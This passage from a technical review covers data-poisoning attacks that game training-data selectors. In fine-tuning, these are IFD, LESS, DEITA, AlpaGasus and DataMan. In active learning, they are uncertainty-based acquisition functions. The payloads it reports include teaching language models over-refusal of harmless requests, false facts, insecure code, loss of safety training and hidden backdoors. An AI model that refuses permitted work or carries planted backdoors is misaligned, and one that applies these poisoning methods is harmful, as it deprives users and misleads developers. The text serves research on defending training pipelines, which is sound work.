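Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so each record has more influence on the finished model. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often collect fine-tuning records from external contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A developer with more records than they need can score them all with an automated selector and train on the top few per cent.

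*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) reported that filtering training data by quality helped defend against poisoned instruction records. Two studies from October 2026 tested adversaries who tailor their records to the selector. What each selector measures helps explain why these adversaries succeeded against some selectors and failed against others.

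### What the selectors reward

*Instruction-following difficulty*, or IFD, measures how much an instruction helps a model predict the answer that goes with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, defined it using the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that is low when the model finds each word of the answer likely:

IFD = (loss on the answer when the model sees the instruction) ÷ (loss on the answer alone).

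If the loss is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.6 with it, the IFD is 0.8. A low score means that the model can already use the instruction well, so it would learn little from the record. A score just under 1 means that the instruction barely helps, and IFD's developers treat such records as difficult and therefore useful. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict. The developers take this as a sign that the instruction and answer do not match, and they discard the record.

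In one set of tests, models trained on the top-scoring 5% of the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,002 records, performed better than models trained on the whole dataset. Training on the lowest-scoring records produced the worst models of any method compared.

Researchers still use IFD. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies it to training data for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and discards every record that scores 1 or more. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a later version that divides perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this version depends on the difference between the two losses rather than their ratio. The cutoff of 1 means the same thing in both versions, but the two versions can rank records differently.

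LESS selects data for a particular task. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a handful of examples of the task and look for records that would push the model's parameters in a similar direction. For a record z, the score is

score(z) = the largest value, over subtasks j, of Σᵢ ηᵢ × cos(gᵢⱼ, Γᵢ(z)).

Here gᵢⱼ is the average gradient of the example questions for subtask j at stage i of a short trial run, Γᵢ(z) is the direction of the update that z would cause, and ηᵢ is the learning rate at that stage. The cosine is 1 when the directions match and −1 when they are opposite. LESS uses the cosine because short answers tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking. Training on the top 5% of about 270,000 records often beat training on all of them, and a small model could choose data for a larger one. The score does not take into account whether the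 answer is true or safe, and some attacks try to inflate such influence scores directly.

DEITA and AlpaGasus rely on ratings by a language model. For DEITA, *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite 2,000 records in several steps, making the instructions more complex and the answers better, and then to rank the versions. Two smaller models learned to predict these rankings. DEITA multiplies their complexity and quality scores, then selects records from the highest product down, skipping any too similar to those already chosen. ChatGPT rewrote the answers mainly to improve their helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail, and factual accuracy was not one of these aims.

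In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 records that scored at least 4.5. This removed 88% of the coding records, compared with 82% of all records, and the resulting model was no better at coding than one trained on the full dataset.

All four methods date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers tested them on models that are now old. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many selectors do worse than random choice when picking large training sets from pools of millions of records. The attacks below therefore matter most to teams that choose a small set from a moderately sized pool, as in the experiments.

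### Submitting the version that scores best

A poisoned record has to score well and still carry its payload, but the changes that raise its score often remove the harm. Suppose the payload is *over-refusal*, which means teaching the model to turn down harmless requests. A rater that scores helpfulness will rate an answer above a refusal, so the obvious way to raise the record's score is to replace the refusal with an answer. Similarly, the surest way to raise a false claim's accuracy rating is to correct it. But if the supplier leaves the payload crude, the record may look like poor training data.

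In utility-hijacking, a tactic Ren and colleagues describe, the supplier gets around this by keeping the payload fixed and varying the rest of the record. For each instruction, the supplier produces several versions of the harmful record, scores them with a copy of the selector, and submits the highest-scoring version that still carries the payload. The supplier does not need to train a model.

A rough calculation shows why choosing among versions can help so much. Before any such choice, IFD kept refusal records at an enrichment of 1.21. Since E = S_p/b, about 18% of those records survived at a 15% budget. If each of ten versions independently had an 18% chance of clearing the cutoff, at least one would clear it with probability 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Ren and colleagues used ten versions per record in this experiment and reached an enrichment of 6.07, a survival rate of 91%.

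The same calculation overestimates survival for DEITA. Its enrichment for refusals started at 0.27, a survival rate of about 4%, so ten independent attempts should have raised survival to about 34%, but the measured rate was 14%. Versions of one record are not really independent, and the cutoff rises as more poison scores well. But the gap also suggests that DEITA gives refusals low scores however they are worded.

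### Which payloads get through which selectors

Ren and colleagues tested three payloads: over-refusal, false facts and insecure code. In the main tests, poison made up between 6% and 10% of the pool, and the selector kept the top 15% (the budget). The last column of the table gives the survival rate, which is the enrichment multiplied by the budget.

| Payload | Selector | Enrichment, E | Poisoned records kept, S_p |
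|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | IFD | 6.07 | 91% |
| Over-refusal | LESS | 5.18 | 78% |
| Over-refusal | DEITA | 0.93 | 14% |
| False facts | IFD | 3.63 | 54% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.59 | 54% |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.17 | 3% |
| False facts | LESS | 0.09 | 1% |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 100% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0% |

IFD, LESS and DEITA each admitted one payload readily and blocked another. IFD increased the share of refusals and false facts in the selected data but rejected all the insecure code. DEITA kept all the insecure code and slightly reduced the share of refusals. A developer who doesn't know which payload to expect therefore can't solve the problem by switching to a "safe" selector. For this reason, Ren and colleagues propose requiring two dissimilar selectors to agree, alongside an audit of suppliers.

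The definitions of the scores suggest explanations for some of these results, though the experiments did not test them. AlpaGasus rates accuracy, which false facts lack, whereas a detailed and relevant falsehood can score well on DEITA's criteria. Refusals read much the same whatever the request, so the request does little to help a model predict them, and IFD gives higher scores to such responses.

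DEITA's enrichment of 6.67 for insecure code is the highest possible at a 15% budget, because it means that DEITA selected every poisoned record (6.67 × 0.15 = 1). This is why poison made up about 42% of the training set in the earlier example.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the selected data. With refusals chosen by IFD, the model refused 94% of harmless requests, up from 0%, while its score on a general capability test barely changed, from 73.2 to 73.0. With DEITA, whose enrichment for the same payload was slightly below 1, it refused only 1%. These tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the 94% is best read as a historical result.

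The insecure-code experiment used Qwen3-32B, a larger open model from 2025. In three training runs, the poisoned models produced insecure code on 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test prompts, while models trained on clean data produced none. The insecure code let outside input run system commands, failed to check the certificates that secure a connection, or loaded untrusted data unsafely. Scores on HumanEval, a standard test of whether code works, fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. A developer who checked only whether the code ran correctly would probably not have noticed a problem.

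Ren and colleagues narrowed the code payload to the three weaknesses after they had trained the models, and they did not retrain them. The 42% describes the narrowed pool, while the 56 of 90 comes from models trained on a selection from the earlier, wider pool. Together, the two figures do not show that a training set with 42% poison produces 56 insecure outputs.

The effect of false facts was smaller. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the data that DEITA selected reduced its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, by 7.2 percentage points. Data selected by AlpaGasus, which had rejected nearly all the poison, reduced it by 0.3 points. Across six selectors, higher enrichment generally went with a larger loss of truthfulness (rank correlation −0.77). Ren and colleagues call this a trend because it rests on only six data points.

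### What the random-selection controls show

A selector could make an attack worse by letting in more poisoned records than random selection would, or by favouring the ones that do the most damage. Ren and colleagues ran one control relevant to each possibility.

The first control used over-refusal records that the supplier had adapted to LESS. The adaptation had raised enrichment from 1.85 to 5.18 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.93 to 5.67 on Llama 3 8B. When Ren and colleagues instead chose the same number of training records at random from the poisoned pool, enrichment was 1.11 and the refusal rate fell from 19% to 1%. The poisoned records had the same text in both cases, so the text alone did not cause the refusals. Random selection picked too few of these records to have much effect.

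However, enrichment does not determine the harm. Enrichment was fairly similar in the LESS and IFD experiments, but the refusal rate was 19% in the LESS experiment and 94% in the IFD experiment. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The second control, run on Qwen3-32B, used false facts and held the amount of poison constant. The pool had 5,000 clean records and 500 poisoned ones. Two training sets of 825 records each contained the same 625 clean records and 200 poisoned ones. In one set, IFD had selected the poisoned records, and in the other they were drawn at random from the 500.

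| Training data | Correct on TruthfulQA multiple choice | Truthful when writing its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 36.2% | 67.9% |
| 200 false facts selected by IFD | 30.7% | 64.1% |
| 200 false facts chosen at random | 30.7% | 63.1% |

The records IFD selected were no more harmful than the random ones, so there is no sign that IFD picks out especially harmful falsehoods. However, each condition had only one training run, which is too few to rule out a small difference.

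Selection still raised the number of false facts to 200, when a random choice of 825 records from the whole pool would have included about 75. The control deliberately removed this difference by fixing the count. Together, the two controls suggest that these selectors do damage by letting in more poison, and that the particular records they choose make little difference, at least for false facts.

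Over three runs, training on IFD-selected sets reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. Training on the whole pool, with all 500 false facts, reduced it by 3.4 points, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The selected sets did more damage with fewer poisoned records, perhaps because poison made up 24% of their records, compared with 9% of the whole pool. But the whole pool also contained eight times as many clean records, so the extra clean training could explain some or all of the difference.

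For other payloads, the choice of records may matter a great deal. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) studied backdoors in Llama 3 8B and held the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned records fixed. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned records were used. An attacker who chose the records carefully could therefore do much better than a test with randomly chosen records would suggest. The study did not include a quality selector, so it does not show that one would favour the most effective records, but it does show that the null result for false facts may not hold for backdoors.

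### Why the top of the ranking decides the outcome

The output of a selector that keeps the best 15% of a pool doesn't depend on how the other 85% are ranked, so the average quality of the poison is a poor predictor of how much of it will be selected. Suppose clean records average 70 points and the cutoff is 85. Poison that averages only 60 will still make up a larger share of the selected data than of the pool if 30% of it scores above 85. The supplier in a utility-hijacking attack needs only the best version of each record to score above the cutoff.

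Ren and colleagues built their analysis, which they call CREST, on this observation. Writing out b in E = S_p/b gives

E = S_p / (rS_p + (1 − r)S_c).

The scores enter this formula only through the two survival rates. Whenever S_p is larger than S_c, the selector concentrates the poison.

The formula also explains why enrichment rose when poison became rarer in the IFD test described earlier. If the cutoff is fixed and S_p exceeds S_c, a lower poisoning rate r makes the denominator smaller, so enrichment rises. In practice the cutoff also falls, because fewer places are taken by high-scoring poisoned records. In that test, reducing the poison from 10% to 1% of the pool raised its survival rate from 35% to 54%. An attacker who supplies a few poisoned records can therefore get a larger proportion of them accepted than one who supplies many.

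A larger budget has the opposite effect. As b approaches 100%, the selection includes nearly every record, so enrichment must approach 1. For the three vulnerable pairs that Ren and colleagues tracked, enrichment fell as the budget rose from 10% to 40%. It did not always fall between 2% and 10%, because a few records near the cutoff can change the result when the selected set is very small.

To estimate the danger before training, they propose an upper-tail statistic, q_f(b), which is the share of poisoned records that score above the cutoff for selecting the top b of the clean records alone. At a 15% budget, this share was at least 59.6% for the three vulnerable pairs they measured and at most 0.8% for the three resistant ones.

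The statistic is close to the survival rate but not identical. AlpaGasus had a q_f of zero for false facts but still selected about 13 of the 500 poisoned records. This is because 15% of the 5,000 clean records is 750, while 15% of the full pool of 5,500 is 825. The selector therefore took 75 more records from further down the ranking, and some of those were poisoned.

The clean separation between the two groups is limited evidence because it rests on six pairs, four with false facts and two with insecure code. These exclude the most informative case, over-refusal under DEITA, where the enrichment of 0.93 is close to the boundary. q_f is also bound to agree with enrichment in most cases, because it measures nearly the same thing as the survival rate. It is useful in practice because a developer can compute it with one scoring pass, without training a model. But the developer needs a labelled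 set of poisoned records, so q_f can test a selector against a known payload and cannot find an unknown one.

### Larger scoring models

IFD was easier to manipulate with false facts when a more capable model computed its losses. Ren and colleagues scored the same pool with three sizes of Qwen3 and kept the top 5% each time.

| Size of scoring model | Enrichment | Poisoned records kept |
|---|---|---|
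| 8 billion parameters | 2.84 | 14% |
| 14 billion parameters | 5.12 | 26% |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.04 | 35% |

The larger models placed more of the false records among their highest scores. The experiment did not isolate a cause, but the definition of IFD suggests a plausible one. A larger model has probably learned more of the correct answers, so it assigns a low probability to a false answer when given the question. The loss with the instruction then stays high relative to the loss without it, and the resulting high IFD score marks the record as difficult and worth learning from. If this explanation is right, the better a model has learned the facts, the more IFD would favour records that contradict them.

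If so, the result should not extend to selectors such as AlpaGasus, where a more knowledgeable rater ought to catch more errors. The rule of discarding examples that score above 1 might also remove some of the most surprising falsehoods. The published experiments don't test either prediction.

The supplier can exploit this effect by using a smaller model as a stand-in for the largest one. False-fact records prepared with the 8-billion-parameter model reached an enrichment of 7.07 against the 32-billion-parameter model.

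The supplier needs to know roughly how the selector works. Ren and colleagues considered feedback ranging from exact scores to none, but excluded fully private selectors, selectors designed with safety in mind, and suppliers who learn slowly from which of their records buyers accept. The results therefore apply most directly to buyers who use an unmodified published method.

### Optimising for quality and harm together

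Utility-hijacking keeps the payload fixed and searches for a better score. In a 2026 study of poisoning after data selection, Li and colleagues instead optimised records for both harm and quality. Their payload causes a general loss of safety training, so the fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests it would previously have refused.

The attack, called Bi-QSTO, has two objectives. The first is harmful influence. For a record x, this is the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of a set of openly harmful examples:

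P(x) = cos(g(x), ḡ_h).

Training on a record with a high P(x) moves the model in roughly the same direction as training on harmful examples would, even if the record's text looks harmless. LESS uses a similar comparison to find useful data.

The second objective is a quality score, Q(x), based on the ratings of a selector called DataMan. Li and colleagues combine the two by maximising

P(x) − λ × [max(0, τ − Q(x))]².

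If the quality is at or above the threshold τ, the second term is zero and only harmful influence counts. Below the threshold, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, weighted by λ.

They mixed 100 poisoned records with 1,900 ordinary ones from Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions and answers, and used DataMan to remove between 0% and 90% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned a model on what was left and gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the average ratings for Llama 3 8B, which scored 1.28 before any fine-tuning.

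| Data removed | Openly harmful records kept | Harm score | Optimised records kept | Harm score | Harm score with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.64 | 100% | 3.94 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 30% | 4.28 | 100% | 3.71 | 2.92 |
| 30% | 6% | 3.09 | 100% | 3.85 | 2.65 |
| 50% | 6% | 3.20 | 100% | 3.95 | 2.45 |
| 70% | 6% | 3.07 | 100% | 3.96 | 2.22 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.69 | 91% | 4.01 | 1.73 |

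Ordinary quality selection works well against the openly harmful records. Removing the worst 10% of the data eliminated 70 of the 100 harmful records, and removing the worst 90% eliminated them all. However, the 30 records left after the 10% cut were still enough to produce a harm score of 4.28.

When DataMan removed 90% of the data, it kept 91 of the 100 optimised records. A survival rate of 91% at a budget of 10% is an enrichment of 9.1, close to the maximum of 10. Poison rose from 5% of the pool to about 45% of the roughly 200 records that remained. At this level of filtering, the harm score was also above the clean baseline for the other two models, at 3.30 compared with 1.65 for Llama 2 7B and 3.43 compared with 1.69 for Qwen2 7B.

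Before filtering, the attack had much less effect on Llama 2. The model's harm score was 2.55 with the optimised records and 2.25 with clean data alone. Filtering made the attack considerably stronger by discarding the clean records that had diluted it. The clean scores also show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so only the difference from the clean baseline should count as the poison's effect.

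An ablation on Llama 2 gives a rough measure of the conflict between quality and harm. When Li and colleagues trained on the poison alone, the harm score was 4.30 without the stage that enforces quality and 3.58 with it. After 90% filtering, the scores were 3.21 without the stage and 3.30 with it. The quality stage therefore made each record less harmful, but helped enough records survive filtering to only just make up for this. Even without the stage, 88% of the records received one of DataMan's top two ratings, so a stricter selector might have shown a clearer benefit.

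When Li and colleagues applied the same optimisation to harmless records, between 83% and 85% survived the strictest filtering, but they did much less harm than the optimised harmful records. The scores were 2.20 for Llama 2, 2.36 for Llama 3 and 1.63 for Qwen2, which is slightly below the clean baseline.

They also tested an earlier method for finding harmless-looking records that weaken safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) had reported that such records made models three times as harmful as randomly chosen ones did. At most 39% of these records survived 90% filtering, and the harm score was more than marginally above the clean baseline only for Llama 2. An attack that is strong when its records go straight into training can therefore lose most of its effect if a selector filters them first.

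LlamaGuard, a content filter that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful records but only 7 of the 100 optimised ones. The optimised records also did better than the comparison attacks against QuRater and DEITA, two selectors not used to prepare them. Records prepared with Llama 2 7B worked on other models too, including Llama 2 70B, where the harm score after 90% filtering was 2.93.

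Li and colleagues attacked only models from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may have more robust safety training. The harm scores also depend on which model does the rating. Five judge models gave the same set of replies average scores from 3.17 to 3.58, so small differences between conditions deserve little weight. The gaps at 90% filtering are much larger than the differences between judges.

Li and colleagues argue that some poison will always get past a quality cutoff, and they prove a version of this claim. Suppose an attacker can turn ordinary records into poisoned ones while changing each quality score by at most δ. Then, for any cutoff τ,

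P(a poisoned record scores at least τ) ≥ P(an ordinary record scores at least τ + δ).

If δ is small, a cutoff that keeps many good records must also keep many poisoned ones. This is simple to prove, but whether δ is small depends on the payload and the selector. It seems to have been small for the records that Li and colleagues optimised against DataMan. It was probably large for refusals under DEITA, where only 14% survived even after the supplier had chosen the best of ten versions.

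## Attacks on active learning

The selectors in the last section scored records that were already labelled. Active learning starts with unlabelled records and uses the model's own scores to choose which ones to send to an annotator. Developers use it when data is easy to collect but labelling it takes a lot of work. For example, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) reports that labelling every pixel in one street photograph can take more than 90 minutes. An adversary in this setting usually cannot choose the label on a poisoned record, but can influence whether anyone labels it.

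### How a model chooses what people label

In active learning, a developer trains a model on a small labelled set, then applies it to a large unlabelled pool. An *acquisition function* turns the model's output for each record into a score, and the top-scoring records go to an annotator. The developer adds the newly labelled records to the training set, retrains the model, scores the rest of the pool again, and repeats this cycle until the labelling budget runs out. A variant called stream-based active learning scores each record when it arrives and sends it to the annotator if the score passes a fixed threshold, rather than ranking the records.

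The most common acquisition functions measure how uncertain the model is. If a classifier gives class k the probability pₖ, then

entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

margin = highest probability − second-highest probability

least confidence = 1 − highest probability.

The selector takes the records with the highest entropy, the smallest margin or the highest least-confidence score. Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes, and produces these probabilities for four of them:

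| Picture | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

If the annotator can label only one picture, entropy selects D, because all three classes remain plausible. Margin selects B, where two classes are almost tied, and least confidence selects C, whose leading class has the lowest probability. These methods are known as uncertainty sampling, which *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) describes as still the most popular way to choose from a pool.

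A record can get the same uncertainty score whether it would teach the model something or someone made it ambiguous on purpose. A harmful record here has to look unusual, rather than look good to a quality rater as in the fine-tuning attacks. Screening out unusual records is an awkward remedy because, as Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) point out in *Double-Cross Attacks*, they are often the ones that carry the new information the model needs.

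In malware detection, adversaries already write much of what enters the unlabelled pool. New malicious programs appear constantly, and *Trident* (2026) describes active learning, in which experts periodically label new files, as the predominant way to keep detectors up to date. Malware developers often submit early versions of their own programs to public detection tools.

### The first attacks, and whether annotators have to make mistakes

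Researchers working on spam and intrusion detection raised the problem early. *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012) described the contest between attacker and learner as a game and proposed two attacks, one adding records and one deleting them. Both made a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, less efficient at choosing what to have labelled.

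*Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) argues that security systems need active learning more than most systems do, because attackers keep changing their methods and the systems constantly need labels for new material. But active learning, it argues, also adds new vulnerabilities and amplifies existing ones. The paper presents this as an open problem and proposes a software testbed for studying it. In its example attack, the adversary adds one record per round near the boundary between two classes, choosing the record whose label would reduce accuracy the most.

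Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), a Pennsylvania State University team led by a different Miller, disputed the assumptions behind this example in *Adversarial Learning*. They objected that the attacker had to know the exact classifier after every round and the true distribution of the data, which even an insider would not know. They also thought the attack relied on annotators mislabelling some records near the boundary, though they noted that the 2014 paper did not state this clearly. Careful annotators can limit an attack only if it depends on such mistakes.

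The Penn State team therefore designed an attack to work against an annotator who never makes mistakes. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) and positions the line mainly by the labelled records closest to it. In each round, the attacker projects copies of all the training records onto the current line, where the classifier is most uncertain. The attacker then estimates how much labelling each copy would improve the classifier (its expected utility) and adds the copy with the lowest estimate to the pool. The selector is almost certain to pick this copy, so the annotator's work improves the classifier as little as possible.

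The first test used two overlapping clouds of points, for which the ideal boundary was a vertical line. The attack tilted the classifier's boundary and reduced its accuracy for roughly the first 15 labels. The classifier then recovered, because correctly labelled points on a nearly correct boundary help to refine it.

The delay was much longer when the classifier had to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes, where each example has 784 pixel values instead of two coordinates. Uncertainty sampling chose the attacker's image every time, and the attack turned it from the best of the strategies tested into the worst. Mixing it at random with a second selection rule largely restored its performance. A later section covers this defence.

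The first test shows that an attack can work without annotator errors, because every point in it had a correct label by definition. The evidence from the digits is weaker because some of the attacker's images were a five and a six superimposed, and the annotator was another support vector machine, which had to choose one or the other. A person might have answered "neither", a possibility that Miller, Hu and colleagues themselves raise when they criticise earlier attacks. Later attacks avoid this problem by using images that people recognise easily but the model does not.

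### Making different images look identical to the model

Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked a common method for training on small datasets. The developer uses a large pretrained network, unchanged, to convert each image into a list of numbers called features, and trains only a small classifier on these features. The attacker knows which pretrained network the developer uses, often a public one, but knows nothing about the classifier or the acquisition function.

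For each image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖,

where f is the pretrained network, μ is one fixed point in the space of features, and β sets the penalty for large changes to the image. To a person, the altered picture still shows a horse or a dog. After conversion, though, all the poisoned images land at almost the same point. Müller and Böttinger chose the point where every feature is zero. Ordinary images hardly ever produce it, so the small classifier is uncertain about it from the start.

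Labelling normally reduces a classifier's uncertainty, but labelling these images leaves it just as uncertain. Suppose the images at μ come equally from ten classes and annotators label them correctly. The classifier can't tell the images apart, so the best it can do is give each class a probability of 10%. The entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten classes. The remaining poisoned images therefore stay at the top of the ranking.

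In the experiments, the classifier trained on 20 clean images and then requested 500 labels from a pool that included 500 poisoned records. The table gives the share of the poisoned records for which the classifier requested labels, the share expected by chance, and its accuracy with and without the attack. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 are image collections, and the audio set contains spoken commands.

| Dataset | Layers in the small classifier | Poison selected | Expected by chance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
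|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| Audio | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| STL-10 | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Audio | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

In the first row, all 500 requests went to poisoned images. This gives an enrichment of 1/0.126, or about 7.9, the maximum for that pool. On CIFAR-10, where poisoned images made up a much smaller share of the pool, the same result gives an enrichment of about 77.

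Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from wasted labels rather than from what the poison taught the classifier. When all 500 requests go to poisoned images, the only clean training data is the original 20 images, and a classifier trained on 20 images would do badly even without an attack. The two-layer result on STL-10 fits this explanation. About 70 of the 500 requests there went to clean images, and accuracy under attack was 70%, twice the one-layer figure. But the two classifiers also differ in other ways, and the experiments did not include a classifier trained only on the 20 clean images.

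The attack also depends on the pretrained network staying fixed. It had no effect when Müller and Böttinger let training update that network, but updating it takes more labels than a developer has at the start. Although a person looking at the images would struggle to spot the changes, a developer who tested the classifier would notice its poor accuracy.

### Backdoors that pass both selection and labelling

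Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues designed Double-Cross, an attack that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. In their example, a website screens advertisements with a classifier, and an attacker uploads harmless advertisements that carry a faint pattern. The pattern makes the classifier uncertain, so the advertisements go to a person, who correctly marks them as acceptable. After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with acceptable advertisements, and the attacker can add it to prohibited ones.

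The pattern has to be faint enough not to distract the annotator but strong enough to lower the model's confidence. The attacker trains a small neural network to produce patterns that minimise

L = L_stealth + L_selection.

The first term penalises a pattern whose overall strength falls outside a chosen range. The second depends on what the attacker can observe. In the grey-box version, the attacker sees the model's class probabilities and knows that it selects by margin, so the second term is proportional to the average margin. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so the second term penalises each image that the model labels correctly, because a model tends to be less certain about the images it gets wrong. The formula has no term for the backdoor itself, which the model learns because the same pattern appears on many images from one class.

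The main tests used a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. After retraining, the model assigned more than 90% of images with the pattern to the attacker's class, in both the grey-box and black-box settings. For one class, this took 778 poisoned images among about 1.2 million. Spreading 512 poisoned images evenly over two retraining rounds had more effect than using them all in one.

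The team obtained the 90% figure using a stronger version of the pattern on the test images than on the training images, which raises the success rate but makes the pattern easier to see. The black-box attack was less successful on collections of small images, averaging 68% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 48% across those of SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All the victim models are old, so these figures are historical.

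In June 2020, the team also tried the selection and labelling steps on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service, attacking only its own model. By default, SageMaker sent images with a margin below 0.5 to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and let the model label the rest (the next section covers the risks of this). The team had prepared its poisoned images for a stricter cutoff of 0.3, so all of them qualified for human labelling.

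They then sent out 1,000 images, 210 of them poisoned, and collected labels from three workers for each. The workers had no warning that some images might be malicious. 98.1% of the poisoned images received the label the attacker wanted, while 99.1% of the clean images received the correct one.

The attacker wanted the workers to give each poisoned image its true label, such as "Rottweiler" for a Rottweiler with a faint pattern over it. The workers did so for 98.1% of the poisoned images and answered "unsure" for the rest. The 98.1% therefore measures how often careful workers could label an image correctly despite the pattern. The team did not retrain a model on these labels, and relied on its laboratory results for that last step.

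### Raising uncertainty with full access to the model

*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) measured both how much poison the acquisition function selects and how well the resulting backdoor works. Its attack, ALA, assumes a white-box attacker with access to the model just before its first selection. The model already performs well on familiar data, and the developer wants to adapt it to new, unlabelled data. To imitate the new data, the team blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded test images until the model misclassified each one. The attacker can alter 0.5% or 1% of this pool but can't change any labels.

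ALA starts with one class and takes the images the model is most uncertain about, then adds a backdoor trigger from earlier research to each. The trigger can make the model more certain, so ALA also makes many variants of each image with small changes in noise, blur or brightness. It applies the trigger to all of them, keeps the one with the highest entropy and repeats the process. The true class of the image stays the same throughout.

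The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, before the search and after 15 repetitions. Active learning runs for ten rounds and selects 1% of the pool in each.

| Selector | Poison selected in first round, before search | After search | Final attack success, before search | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
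| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The CIFAR-10 pool holds 10,000 images, so 50 are poisoned and the first round selects 100. Entropy sampling selects 89.4% of the poisoned images, or about 45, so they make up nearly half of the first batch sent to annotators. The enrichment is 0.894/0.01, or about 89, out of a possible 100. All of the poisoned images belong to one class, and a developer who monitors each batch might notice the imbalance.

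Enrichment is lower over all ten rounds, at about 9, because the selector keeps 10% of the pool. Poison makes up around 4.5% of the newly labelled images. Under entropy selection, the first batch missed 10% of the poison, and almost none of that was selected later. The study suggests that retraining moves the model's decision boundaries, which would make images that ALA had tuned to the old model less uncertain to the new one.

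Even before the search, entropy sampling selected poison at about 24 times the rate expected by chance, because ALA starts from images that are already uncertain. The search had less effect under margin sampling. The experiments don't isolate a reason, but the definitions of the scores suggest one. Raising entropy tends to lower the highest probability too, so the search also helps against least confidence, but it doesn't necessarily bring the top two classes closer together. For example, picture D earlier has the highest entropy of the four but a fairly wide margin.

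To test how much selection still limited the attack, the team ran a control that forced all the poisoned images into the first batch. The backdoor then succeeded 46.0% of the time, about the same as the 43.7% and 48.2% that ALA achieved under entropy and least-confidence selection. Selection was no longer the main obstacle, and a more effective attack would need a trigger that the model learns more readily. The attack did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean images.

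The study's headline success rate of 94% comes from SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned. This rate overstates the effect of manipulating selection, because the same backdoor succeeded 75% to 84% of the time when the developer chose images at random. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoned, the attack succeeded only 44% to 48% of the time, but the rate under random selection was about 16%, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence that attacking the selector matters.

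Results with a second trigger show that getting poisoned images selected is not enough for the attack to succeed. On SVHN with 1% poison, entropy sampling selected 62% of the images carrying that trigger in the first round, yet the final success rate was 10%, about chance for ten classes. Forcing all of the poison into the first batch made no difference. The study is recent, but its victim models were small image classifiers of much older design, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

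### What an attacker can do without the model

ALA lost its advantage when the attacker did not have the victim's model. When the team prepared poison on one model and used it against others with a different architecture or different random starting values, the survival rate and attack success rate fell to roughly the level of random selection. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer, such as preparing the poison on several models at once, did not help. The images with the highest entropy differed from model to model, even when the models performed about equally well.

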